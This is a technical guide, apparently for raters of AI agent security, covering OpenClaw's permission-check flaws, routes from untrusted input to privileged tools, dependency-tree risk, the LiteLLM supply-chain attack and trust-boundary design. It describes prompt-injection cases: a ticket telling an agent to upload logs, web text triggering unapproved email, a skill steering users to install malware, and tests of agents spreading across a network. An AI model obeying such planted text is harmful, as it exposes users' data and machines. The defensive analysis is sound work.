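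The order of operations is hard to check when a permission check is several function calls away from the action it guards. OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind in its Telegram code. OSV's *GHSA-h656-5vcf-cm23* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that OpenClaw downloaded incoming media and wrote it to disk before it had finished checking the sender. In outline, the code worked like this:

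```
file = download(message.media)
save(file)
if sender is not permitted:
    return
process(message, file)
```

A stranger could therefore make OpenClaw download and store files even though it would then reject the message. A reviewer who looked for the sender check would have found one, and a test that sent a message from a stranger would have passed unless it also looked for files on the disk. Moving the check to the top fixes the flaw but does not change the outline's V(G), which stays at 2, or its nesting depth, cognitive complexity or Halstead volume.

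The same mistake appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. OSV's *GHSA-792q-qw95-f446* describes a narrow path in the Signal code where a message containing only an emoji reaction could queue an event and return before reaching the access check. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.22* reports that button presses and similar callbacks could trigger actions before OpenClaw finished checking the sender, and classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Behavior Order". On 31 March, four weeks after the Telegram notice, GCVE's *GHSA-v2v2-f783-358j* (2026) described almost the same media flaw in the code for Zalo, a Vietnamese chat service.

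A score for each function cannot show this pattern, because each chat adapter had its own version of the sequence and could get it wrong separately. A rater should therefore also count the places in the code that enforce the same rule. One shared function that every adapter must call before doing anything else is easier to check than a dozen copies, even if the shared function has a higher V(G).

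### Control flow chosen by the model

The measures so far assume that the code determines what can happen next, but in an agent the model's output determines many of the next steps. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, note that traditional code review depends on reviewers being able to work out a program's possible paths before release. Nobody can know beforehand exactly which tools an agent will call or in what order. Errico and colleagues point out that this unpredictability is intentional, since users expect an agent that hits an error to try another approach.

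For example, a runtime's main loop can have only one decision, whether the model's output includes another tool call, which gives V(G) = 2. With ten tools, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. Adding an eleventh tool raises that to 161,051 but leaves V(G) at 2.

Text can also steer an agent without adding a branch to the code. An instruction such as "never email a file without asking" reads like a condition, but no complexity tool counts it. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer whose support ticket tells the agent to collect all available logs and upload them to an outside address. The agent might do so through valid tool calls, with no fault in its code. If the agent saves the request in memory, the text could also influence later sessions.

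Configuration can have the same effect. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program with two agents that share a memory. One searches the web and can hand work to the other, which can send email. A single setting requires approval each time the email tool is used. If a developer changed that setting, text from a web page could lead to an email that no person had approved, but every complexity score for the program's own code would stay the same.

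Ordinary analysis tools miss many of these connections because agent frameworks create them through declarations rather than function calls. Wang and colleagues built a tool that recognizes 143 such declarations across five frameworks. It maps the connections a program permits because it cannot predict which ones the model will use.

### Counting routes to privileged actions

A useful extra measure for an agent is the number of routes from untrusted input to a privileged action, such as running a command or sending a file. Wang and colleagues' tool reports a route when three conditions hold:

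1. Text from a prompt can influence an agent.
2. The agent can call a sensitive tool.
3. The influenced text can end up in the arguments that the agent passes to that tool.

The tool found at least one such route in 238 of the 5,399 open-source agent programs tested, or 4.4%. Those 238 programs had 4,357 such routes, about 18 each. The study leaves out finished products such as OpenClaw, so a rater would have to adapt the tool or trace OpenClaw's routes by hand.

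Counting sensitive operations alone would be quicker but much less informative, because it would not show whether the agent's input reaches them or is checked first. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three functions that execute the same kind of command. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command, the second replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third checks it against an allowlist. Across 67 agent projects, Cui's tool found 23,866 sensitive operations. It could trace input to 41% of them and found signs of a protective check for 13%. These percentages reflect only what the tool could detect, and Cui notes that it analyzes TypeScript, OpenClaw's main language, less well than Python.

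A rater can count routes by hand by listing the sources of untrusted text, such as chat messages, web pages, incoming files, skills and stored memories, and the privileged tools. Any text in the prompt might influence any tool call, so every source connects to every tool unless the code keeps them apart. Five sources and four privileged tools make 20 routes. Removing shell access would eliminate five of them, and keeping web pages out of the prompt would eliminate four. A rater could therefore see the benefit of a design change that barely affects V(G).

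For each route, the rater should record:

- which check protects it, and whether the check finishes before the action starts;
- how many function calls separate the check from the action;
- which settings can turn the check off;
- whether the agent can repeat the action without a limit.

The last item comes from *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which looks for feedback loops that can keep triggering costly or lasting actions without an effective limit.

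A route is not necessarily a vulnerability. Cui tested 22 sensitive behaviours by reproducing them. Twenty had adequate protection under the test conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still awaiting disclosure.

### Reporting the scores

An average is a poor summary of these measures because most functions in a large program are simple. Suppose a program has 990 functions with V(G) = 2 and ten with V(G) = 50. The average is 2.48 and the median is 2, although the ten complex functions might include the code that checks permissions. A total is also a poor summary because every function adds at least one to it, and Campbell notes that an application's total largely follows its line count.

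A rater should instead list the highest-scoring functions on the routes to privileged actions, with the cyclomatic and cognitive complexity of each. A complicated function that draws a menu matters much less than a moderately complicated one that approves shell commands. The list should also include any simple function that decides permissions, because a low score doesn't rule out a serious flaw, as `mayRun` shows. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code was generally simpler than human code but had more high-risk vulnerabilities.

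Many organisations limit cyclomatic complexity to 10. The number comes from a 1976 paper by McCabe, who called it "a reasonable, but not magical, upper limit". He wanted to keep Fortran modules small enough for programmers to test every independent path, and did not derive the limit from data on security flaws. The paper's main evidence was that ranking 24 subroutines from a graphics system by complexity gave nearly the same order as the project team's ranking by reliability. The team had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary code.

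McCabe made an exception for large case statements. Watson and McCabe later reported that some organisations had successfully used limits as high as 15. They advised going above 10 only if a team had advantages such as experienced staff, a formal design and a comprehensive test plan, and was willing to do the extra testing.

Limits for cognitive complexity have even less support. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, the documentation for a widely used code checker, lists a default limit of 25. However, the 2020 validation study concluded that researchers had not yet identified a meaningful threshold.

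Limits also don't carry over between tools that count differently. Python Code Audit, a security scanner, scores each file rather than each function, according to NoComplexity's *Why Performing a Complexity Check*. The scanner also adds points for some statements that McCabe's method would not count as decisions. A file of twelve functions with one "if" each would score at least 13 and exceed a limit of 10, although each function has a V(G) of only 2. The rater should therefore name the tool, its version and the unit it scores.

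Developers can meet a limit without making the code easier to check. Watson and McCabe describe a developer who divided each module's score by the number of branches in its case statements. Adding a ten-branch statement that did nothing could then cut a score from 90 to 10. Splitting a long function into pieces is a more legitimate way to lower its score, but Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, notes that such restructuring often moves complexity to another level of the program. If a developer split `mayRun` and put the shell check and the workspace check in separate files, each piece would score lower than the original, but a reviewer would be less likely to notice that one check undoes the other.

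## Measuring the dependency tree

NanoClaw's website lists 12 direct runtime dependencies for NanoClaw and 70 for OpenClaw. Direct dependencies are the packages a project declares itself. The website gives no counts for transitive dependencies, which other packages bring in. The package manager installs both kinds, and their code normally runs with the same privileges as the program that loads it. To rate the whole tree, a rater lists every package, finds which ones have known flaws, and checks whether the agent can reach those flaws.

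### Listing and counting the packages

A project's manifest names the packages its developers want and often allows a range of versions for each. A lock file records the exact version the package manager chose for every package, including transitive dependencies. The rater should work from the lock file, because the same manifest can produce a different tree later.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 48,682 skills from ClawHub in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. Where a skill gave only a Python package's name, their scanner picked a version at scan time, so it reported some vulnerable versions that no skill author had specified. About 70% of the skills that used npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had no lock file.

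The procedure has six steps:

1. Resolve the full tree from the lock file of the chosen release. If there is no lock file, install the project in a clean environment and record the result and the date.
2. Count direct and transitive packages separately. Count a package once even if several others need it, but count two versions of it as two, since each can have its own flaws.
3. Record each package's depth, which is the number of links between it and the project. A direct dependency has a depth of 1. If several routes lead to a package, record the shortest and the longest.
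4. Separate runtime packages from development packages, such as test runners and compilers, which run on developers' machines and build servers instead of the user's computer.
5. Match every name and version to published advisories, using a scanner such as OSV-Scanner or Trivy.
6. For each match, test reachability, meaning whether the project can actually execute the vulnerable part of the package.

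An invented agent shows how the counts work:

```
agent
+-- chat-client 4.2          depth 1
|   +-- http-tools 2.1       depth 2
|   |   +-- url-parser 1.0   depth 3
|   +-- logger 3.3           depth 2
+-- database 9.0             depth 1
|   +-- logger 3.3           depth 2
+-- test-runner 6.1          depth 1, development only
    +-- diff-printer 1.4     depth 2, development only
```

This agent has two direct runtime packages and three transitive ones, counting `logger` once. It also has two development packages and a maximum dependency depth of 3.

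The rater can save the list as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the packages in a piece of software. An SBOM usually gives each package's name, version, supplier, identifier and dependencies. SPDX and CycloneDX are the most common formats. When a new advisory appears, a user can search the SBOM for the affected package instead of resolving the tree again. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a companion format called VEX lets developers state whether a known vulnerability affects their product.

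An SBOM made from a lock file leaves out anything the package manager didn't install. For example, if an agent's shell tool calls a video converter already on the user's machine, the rater has to add the converter by hand.

### How large and deep the trees are

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured how much outside code AI software brings in. They selected 48 open-source projects, all with documented production use, that together cover every stage of an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. They fixed a version of each project and resolved its dependencies with the package manager for its language. The 48 projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolved to 11,508 transitive packages.

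The projects' own code came to 82.6 million lines, and the transitive packages added 309 million. That is nearly four lines of dependencies for every line an operator chose. The true ratio is probably higher, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ code. No single agent would install all of this software, so the ratio is more useful to a rater than the totals.

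Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the dependencies of 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and programs built on them. They extracted 6,089 libraries, each with a specific version, from the applications' requirements files, then followed every library's dependencies until they reached packages that had none. This added 2,773 libraries. Of the dependency chains, 46.61% had a depth of 7, and the deepest reached 15.

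They also reported that one application had a dependency "width" of 7,943. That is almost as many as the 8,862 libraries in the whole dataset, so the figure probably counts a package again each time it appears in the tree. A rater who compared it with a count of distinct packages would be badly misled.

About 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. Fixed versions existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities, which suggests that slow updating was a bigger cause than a lack of fixes. Many of the applications were little-used demonstrations that their developers had little reason to maintain, and the libraries were written in Python, so a depth of 7 is only a rough reference point for a TypeScript agent such as OpenClaw.

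### Why deep flaws take longer to find and fix

Suppose someone finds a flaw in `url-parser`, which sits at depth 3 in the invented agent's dependency tree. The developers never chose that package and may not know they ship it. Even if they hear about the flaw, they may not be able to tell whether it affects the agent, because only `http-tools` calls the package directly.

The fix may also require new releases of other packages in the tree. If `http-tools` requires exactly version 1.0 of `url-parser`, its maintainers must publish a release that accepts the fixed version. The maintainers of `chat-client` may then have to do the same before the agent's developers can update. If every package accepts a range of versions that includes the fixed one, the developers can get the fix by refreshing their lock file, and some package managers also let them force a version. Depth therefore shows how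 many people might have to act in the slowest case, and the wait is usually shorter.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, measured several of these delays. They examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models, which imported 388 outside packages. They used a commercial vulnerability database and the packages' release histories to identify and date 890 vulnerabilities. Half had been in a published version for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

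Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%. Model repositories that adopted a fixed version took a median of 11 days to do so once it was available, although one update took 502 days. If a package at depth 7 needed seven updates in a row and each took 11 days, the fix would arrive after 77 days. This estimate may be optimistic, because only nine of the 52 repositories had merged any change related to a vulnerability.

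Liu and colleagues found that 25 of the 33 repositories with dependency files (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version of a dependency. They counted 19.8% of dependencies fixed to one version as vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of those that allowed a range. This comparison overstates the risk of ranges, because a range counted as vulnerable if any version in it was, while a new installation would normally get the newest version. They also did not test whether the projects used the vulnerable code.

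Security fixes only help if developers install them. Li and colleagues rechecked vulnerable ClawHub skills after six months and found that 88.7% of the advisories still applied. Developers had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the skills had received a new version in that time.

### The chance that at least one package fails

Suppose each package has a probability *p* of a serious problem, such as a malicious release, in a given year. The probability that one package has no problem is 1 − *p*. If packages fail independently, the probability that all *n* of them have no problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one problem is:

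1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, the results are:

| Number of packages | Chance of at least one problem in a year |
|---|---|
| 12 (NanoClaw's direct runtime dependencies) | 1.2% |
| 70 (OpenClaw's direct runtime dependencies) | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The value of *p* is only an illustration. At 0.01%, even 1,000 packages would give a chance of just 9.5%.

Transitive packages raise *n* a lot. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites research across ten package ecosystems in which one declared dependency brought in a median of 8 to 10 more. At that rate, NanoClaw would have about 110 to 130 packages in total and OpenClaw about 630 to 770. The formula would give 10% to 12% for NanoClaw and 47% to 54% for OpenClaw. These estimates are very rough, partly because direct dependencies often share transitive ones. A lock file would give the real package counts.

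The formula also assumes that every package has the same *p*, but *p* varies widely between packages. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected, three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) accounted for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. Ten small, stable packages may be safer than one large package that processes untrusted files.

Packages that share maintainers or build systems do not have independent risks of compromise. Suppose 70 packages all pass through one build service, and the only danger is a 0.1% yearly chance that an attacker takes over that service. The yearly chance of at least one compromised package is then 0.1%, compared with 6.8% if each package had its own independent 0.1% risk, but an attack would compromise all 70 at once. The expected number of compromised packages per year is 0.07 in both cases.

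Sharing maintainer accounts or build services across packages may also increase the total risk. A build service gives attackers an extra way into every package that uses it, and they have more reason to target a service that controls 70 packages than any one of those packages. Besides the package count, the rater should therefore record how many maintainer accounts can publish packages in the tree, and which accounts or build services control many packages.

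### The LiteLLM compromise

An attack in March 2026 involved both a shared tool and a transitive dependency. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package, which lets a program use models from many providers, had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how they believe the attack happened. The project's build system used Trivy to scan for vulnerabilities but did not pin it to a specific version, so it ran a compromised copy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to publish on PyPI.

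PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy and adds that the same exploited dependency led to malicious releases of a second package, telnyx. The two packages would have counted as separate risks under the formula for independent failures.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. On machines with access to a Kubernetes cluster, which runs containers across many computers, it also tried to install itself on every computer in the cluster.

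FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack by accident. One of its engineers was using a plugin in the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

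PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. If downloads were evenly spread, LiteLLM would have had roughly 88,000 in that time, though many would have been for older versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that projects may have received a malicious version through another package, such as an agent framework, without requesting LiteLLM directly. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image used pinned versions.

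Several of the measurements in this section would have missed the attack:

- An SBOM for LiteLLM's runtime packages would not have listed Trivy, because Trivy ran only during the build.
- A reviewer who read LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing, since the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.
- A scanner could not have matched the versions to an advisory before one existed. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, circulated the advisory on a security mailing list the day after the attack.
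- A reachability test could have given false reassurance about version 1.82.8, which included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if no program imports LiteLLM.

The rater should also check how the project builds its releases, including whether it uses fixed versions of its build tools, whether those tools can read publishing passwords, and whether users can verify that a package came from the public source code. Dholakia and Jaff said LiteLLM would run its build steps in isolation, replace permanent passwords with short-lived ones, and sign its releases.

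They also planned to wait before adopting new package versions. Waiting even one day would have avoided both malicious releases, but it would also delay every security fix by a day. A sensible policy is to delay routine updates but exempt those that fix a known flaw.

### From a known flaw to an exploitable one

Matching package versions to security advisories produces a long list of flaws, most of which may not matter. Li and colleagues found that 1,555 ClawHub skills depended on a package version with a known vulnerability. Of these, 627 imported the vulnerable package in code that could run, and only 47 (3.0% of the 1,555) let input from the agent reach the vulnerable function. The researchers tried to exploit 14 of the dependency flaws in a sandbox, and none of the attempts worked.

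Reachability is necessary for most attacks but does not guarantee that one will succeed. A project may call a vulnerable function but always pass it a fixed value, or call it only when the user turns on an unusual setting. Someone has to read both the package and the project to find out whether an attack would work, which took the expert annotators of VEX-Bench about 30 minutes per case.

VEX-Bench tests whether AI agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a dependency affects the project that uses it. Shi and colleagues took 75 cases from popular open-source projects in Go, Python and Java. Experts decided that the vulnerability affected the project in only 22 of them. The agents received the project's code and the CVE number and had to find everything else themselves.

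These counts follow from the published rates, which for the models are averages over three runs:

| Method | Affected projects found, out of 22 | False alarms, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 17 | 45 |
| Trivy | 13 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 19 | About 6 |

Both models produced far fewer false alarms than the scanners. But GPT-5.5 dismissed six real problems and Claude Opus 4.6 about three, so a rater should have a person check at least the rejected alerts for packages that handle untrusted input or credentials. Running both models and reviewing their disagreements would be cheap, at about $1.08 per case for GPT-5.5 and $0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6.

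Conventional reachability tools helped less. On the 30 Go cases, OSV-Scanner's reachability mode cut false alarms from 22 to 15 but missed one of the seven affected projects. These tools search for a chain of function calls that leads to the vulnerable code, but they can't reliably determine whether the conditions along that chain can be met.

The agents were weaker at explaining their decisions. GPT-5.5 chose the right category out of five, including "affected", in 78.2% of cases. The reason matters because "the project never calls this function" remains true until the code changes, but a user can make "the default settings prevent it" false by changing a setting.

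The makers of both models have since released stronger ones, so current agents may well do better. However, VEX-Bench has no JavaScript or npm cases, so it doesn't directly test dependency trees like those of OpenClaw and NanoClaw. It also evaluates projects mostly by their default configuration, which is a poor guide to a heavily customized agent.

### Removing dependencies

The easiest way to shrink a dependency tree is to delete packages that the program never uses. More than half of the vulnerable skills that Li and colleagues reviewed by hand did not import the vulnerable package in code that could run. Some skill authors had exported a list of everything installed on their computers. Five of them accounted for 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable Python package versions that skills specified exactly. Deleting such entries also makes later alerts easier to read.

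Replacing a package that the program does use is harder. Ding and Stevens tested how much developers can do with Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language. With help from AI models, they wrote 44 single-file modules, most of which replace popular packages for tasks such as parsing files or making web requests. They compared each module's output with the original package's on the same inputs, then measured the module's speed.

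For the 39 packages that Ding and Stevens compared, the replacements removed 88 distinct packages from the tree, along with 1.46 million lines of code and 128 maintainer accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, the formula would give a 12% chance that an attacker took over at least one of the 128. But the replacements removed no known vulnerabilities, because the versions they had installed had none. Any security benefit therefore comes from avoiding future attacks and undiscovered flaws.

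About two-thirds of the modules were at least half as fast as the originals, and many were faster. The main exceptions were modules that replaced packages relying on compiled code. A pure-Python version of the AES cipher ran 300 to 17,000 times slower than the package it replaced. Ding and Stevens solved this by calling the copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, on the user's machine. That shortens the package list, but the software still depends on outside code being secure. Home-made cryptography can also have flaws that comparing outputs can't detect, such as revealing a key through small differences in running time.

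All 44 modules passed their own tests, but results were less consistent on tests written by other people, which the AI models had not seen. The YAML module passed 67 of 67, the Markdown module 80 of 110, and the file-locking module none of 13. Ding and Stevens attribute many of the failures to different names and interfaces rather than wrong behaviour. They did not report attacking the modules with hostile input, so the study can't show whether the new code has fewer vulnerabilities than the packages it replaced.

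In the skills study's sandbox tests, Li and colleagues exploited 21 of 22 flaws in code that skill authors had written themselves, but none of the 14 dependency flaws. They concluded that registries should prioritize skill authors' own code over dependency alerts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because they searched that code mainly for flaws that let input run commands, while the dependency scan reported known vulnerabilities of every kind.

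The gap also shrinks when measured per skill. Of about 21,600 skills that contained code, Li and colleagues confirmed exploitable flaws in their own code in 315. They found reachable dependency flaws in 47 of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies they could resolve. Both rates are about 1.5%, even though an alert about a skill's own code was much more likely to be serious.

People also find inherited and home-made flaws in different ways. Thousands of projects may use a popular package, so one user's report can lead to an advisory and a fix for everyone. A home-made replacement has perhaps one user and no advisories, and a dependency scanner will never flag it. Replacing a package can therefore improve a project's dependency figures even if the new code is worse.

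Ding and Stevens recommend keeping a package when it depends on fast compiled code, offers a broad set of features, or is too hard to test against a replacement. Small utilities with narrow, stable jobs are better candidates for removal. If a project replaces a package, the rater should count the replacement code in the project's own code size and ask for tests with malformed and hostile input, especially if that code reads messages, files or web pages from strangers.

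## Judging the architecture

A flaw in a dependency, or in the code that replaces one, can do as much harm as the process it runs in allows. The architecture sets that limit by dividing the work and privileges among the program's parts. It also determines how many places in the code must implement the same security check correctly.

An agent's architecture affects its risk separately from the model it runs. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five products built on it. With each agent running the same model, Kimi-K2.5, they tried to make it spread from its own machine to others on the network. They succeeded in 8.33% of these tests on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw, a hosted version that adds a web terminal and file transfer. The percentages are rough, since they fit one and eight successes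 in 12 tests, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance and can't be due to the model.

### Five questions for the rater

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The rater finds these points and then asks what protects them:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How many trust boundaries are there, and what crosses each one? | A diagram, checked against the code, of the messages, files, commands and keys that pass between parts |
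| Does the program enforce each security rule in one place or many? | A search for every function that checks the rule, and for routes that avoid the check |
| Which parts share a process? | A list of running processes, and the code that loads plugins |
| What can each part reach? | The folders, network access, user account and credentials that each process has in the installation under review |
| Do third-party skills and plugins have full trust? | The installation code, any signature check, and the process where the added code runs |

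Documentation answers some of these questions, but it may describe a setup that the user doesn't have. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* has a diagram that separates the trusted Gateway, which holds the chat connections, policies, credentials and saved state, from an area for isolated execution. The page also explains that isolation is off by default, so on an ordinary installation shell commands run on the Gateway's own machine. One OpenClaw command prints where tools will actually run and another checks for risky settings, and their output is better evidence of a user's setup than the diagram.

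The rater should not score an architecture by its number of boundaries alone, because an extra boundary can limit the damage from a fault but also needs checks, which can be wrong. The rater should also record whether the operating system enforces each boundary or only the application's own code does. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for a security layer underneath agents, explains that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine as a library inside the agent's own process, so any code in that process could change the policy or skip it.

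OpenClaw's plugins raise the same problem. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, plugins run in the Gateway's process, and users should treat them as trusted code. OpenClaw's founder wrote in a security post that moving functions into plugins had produced a smaller attack surface and a clearer trust boundary. The attack surface is smaller for people who don't install those plugins. But the moved code keeps its privileges, so this doesn't meet the condition that Pirch and colleagues set for a real gain in security.

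The answers also depend on who uses the agent. OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can give the agent instructions shares its access to tools. A company that puts 20 employees on one Gateway therefore has 20 people inside the trust boundary. Separate agents on one Gateway are only partly isolated. By default they can message each other, and an agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of an agent inside one.

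### Where 470 advisories fell

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, sorted the 470 OpenClaw advisories from early 2026 by the part of the system where each flaw occurred:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy, which decides what may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, including files and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
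| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that enters the prompt | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven critical and 47 high-severity advisories. An attacker who controls it can reach every part it connects.

Suwansathit and colleagues did not adjust these counts for the amount of code in each part or for how much effort researchers had spent examining it, so the counts are not flaw rates. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, command policy was the largest category, at 24.2%. Its count rose from 46 to 77 by April, but its share fell because researchers reported many more flaws in the Gateway and the channels.

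The developers' view of what counts as a vulnerability also affects the distribution. OpenClaw's founder reported that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The founder gave "plugins execute code" as one example of an invalid report. If the design gives plugins full trust, a plugin that misuses that trust breaks no rule. The low number for plugins and skills may therefore partly reflect how the project defines a vulnerability rather than how risky they are.

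The study's main finding is that OpenClaw determined whom and what to trust separately in each layer, and often at each call site (each place where the code invokes a sensitive function). No single policy covered a request from start to finish.

Three weaknesses in OpenClaw's Gateway and the process that runs commands combined into a complete path from a model's tool call to unrestricted commands on the host. Some callers could choose the address that the messaging code connected to, and so could the agent's tools. Anyone with permission to run commands through the Gateway could also change the rules about which commands needed approval. The individual advisories were rated moderate or high, but those ratings didn't reflect the combined effect. The fixes limited connections to known Gateway addresses and blocked rule changes through the ordinary command channel.

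The command policy failed for a different reason. It checked the text of each command, but the shell and the programs it started could interpret that text differently. Developers fixed three such differences between 22 and 24 February, and one fix needed a new module. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted commands directly, without a shell. Users would lose shell features such as command chaining, but the runtime would no longer have to predict how a shell will interpret each command. A rater should give more credit for removing a source of flaws than for a long list of individual patches.

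For the system as a whole, the study proposes one policy boundary between layers. Each request would carry a record of who or what started it, and a single check would compare that origin with the command and its details. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime with some of this structure, which sends requests from built-in tools, plugins and outside tool servers through a common permission layer. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, but the design lets a rater read one layer and then look for ways around it, instead of searching the whole program for checks.

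### The same identity mistake across 15 adapters

OpenClaw's message channels are an example of a design in which every part enforces a rule for itself. The study covers 15 adapters, each of which connects OpenClaw to a different messaging service and has its own code for checking senders. Messaging services usually identify a person by both a permanent ID that the service assigns and a name that the person can change.

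When the Nextcloud Talk adapter checked senders against the list of permitted people, a matching display name was enough, so a stranger using a permitted person's display name would pass. The Telegram adapter had the same flaw with usernames, which someone else can claim once their owner gives them up.

Suwansathit and colleagues closely read the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot. This mistake caused 13 of them, spread over about a dozen adapters. In ten more, OpenClaw accepted webhooks, the automatic notifications that a service sends to an adapter, without properly verifying where they came from. The other 12 involved adapters that leaked credentials or let injected text through to the agent. The study doesn't break down the 84 later channel advisories this way, so a rater shouldn't assume that the same proportions hold for all 119.

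Testing had not caught the identity mistake because the developers thought it was a feature. One of the Telegram tests checked that a message from a permitted username would get through, and it passed. The fix removed username matching and reversed the test's expected result. Some users had already listed people by username, so the developers also wrote a repair tool that replaces each username with the permanent ID.

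Most fixes for these adapters removed code. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers deleted the code that compared names. The right information was already available, since the services document which of their identifiers are permanent.

According to the study, one shared function for identifying senders, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 advisories. That is plausible if someone specified which identifier is permanent on each service and every adapter used the function. But a mistake in the shared function could affect every adapter at once.

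Sharing one check among 15 adapters does not by itself change the expected damage, just as with packages that share a build service. If each check has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of exposed adapters is 0.75 with either 15 separate checks or one shared check. The shared check is better because reviewers can concentrate on it. If the extra attention cut its chance of being wrong to 1%, the expected number of exposed adapters would fall to 0.15. One correction would also repair every adapter.

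Besides counting the places that enforce a rule, the rater should record whether a new adapter can bypass the shared check. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a set of tests that every adapter must pass before the project accepts it. A written guideline would be weaker evidence because a contributor can overlook it.

Two security companies found a similar pattern. AISLE, which reported many of the flaws, described the failed checks as different ways of checking whether the caller is authorized. CertiK found fragile links between identities on different messaging platforms, and policies that did not always match what the program executed. Both companies sell security services and benefit from alarming findings, but the patches in the Texas A&M study support what they found.

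The problem continued after the spring. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarizes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two high-severity and none critical. Recurring causes included permissions that were lost during multi-step requests, several internal names for the same thing, and checks that didn't match the resource the program later used. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaws that needed action. In the same month, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component as a high-severity flaw.

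### Trust in third-party skills

OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the prompt with the same authority as the operator's. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined the code, OpenClaw did not verify a signature or fingerprint for the skills it downloaded, so it could not detect tampering.

The study describes a malicious skill that posed as a financial data tool. It told the agent that users first had to install a helper program, which was malware. A user who followed the agent's advice would have run the program outside all of OpenClaw's checks. The command policy did not apply because the agent never had to execute anything.

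Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and labelling their text in the prompt so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Signing would show that a skill had not changed since its release, but not that its author was honest. Labels would help only if the model took them into account.

OpenClaw's documentation still advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code. The installer warns about plugins from unfamiliar sources, and an operator can add a command that approves or blocks each installation. But OpenClaw does not itself block dangerous code when it installs a plugin. Instead, the project screens uploads to ClawHub, where every skill and plugin gets a security review, according to an announcement on the OpenClaw blog.

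Marketplace screening misses some malicious skills and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that the malicious skills included two programs that steal information from Macs. OpenClaw's founder wrote that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. A rater should therefore treat marketplace review as a filter and still assess what a malicious skill could do once it gets through.

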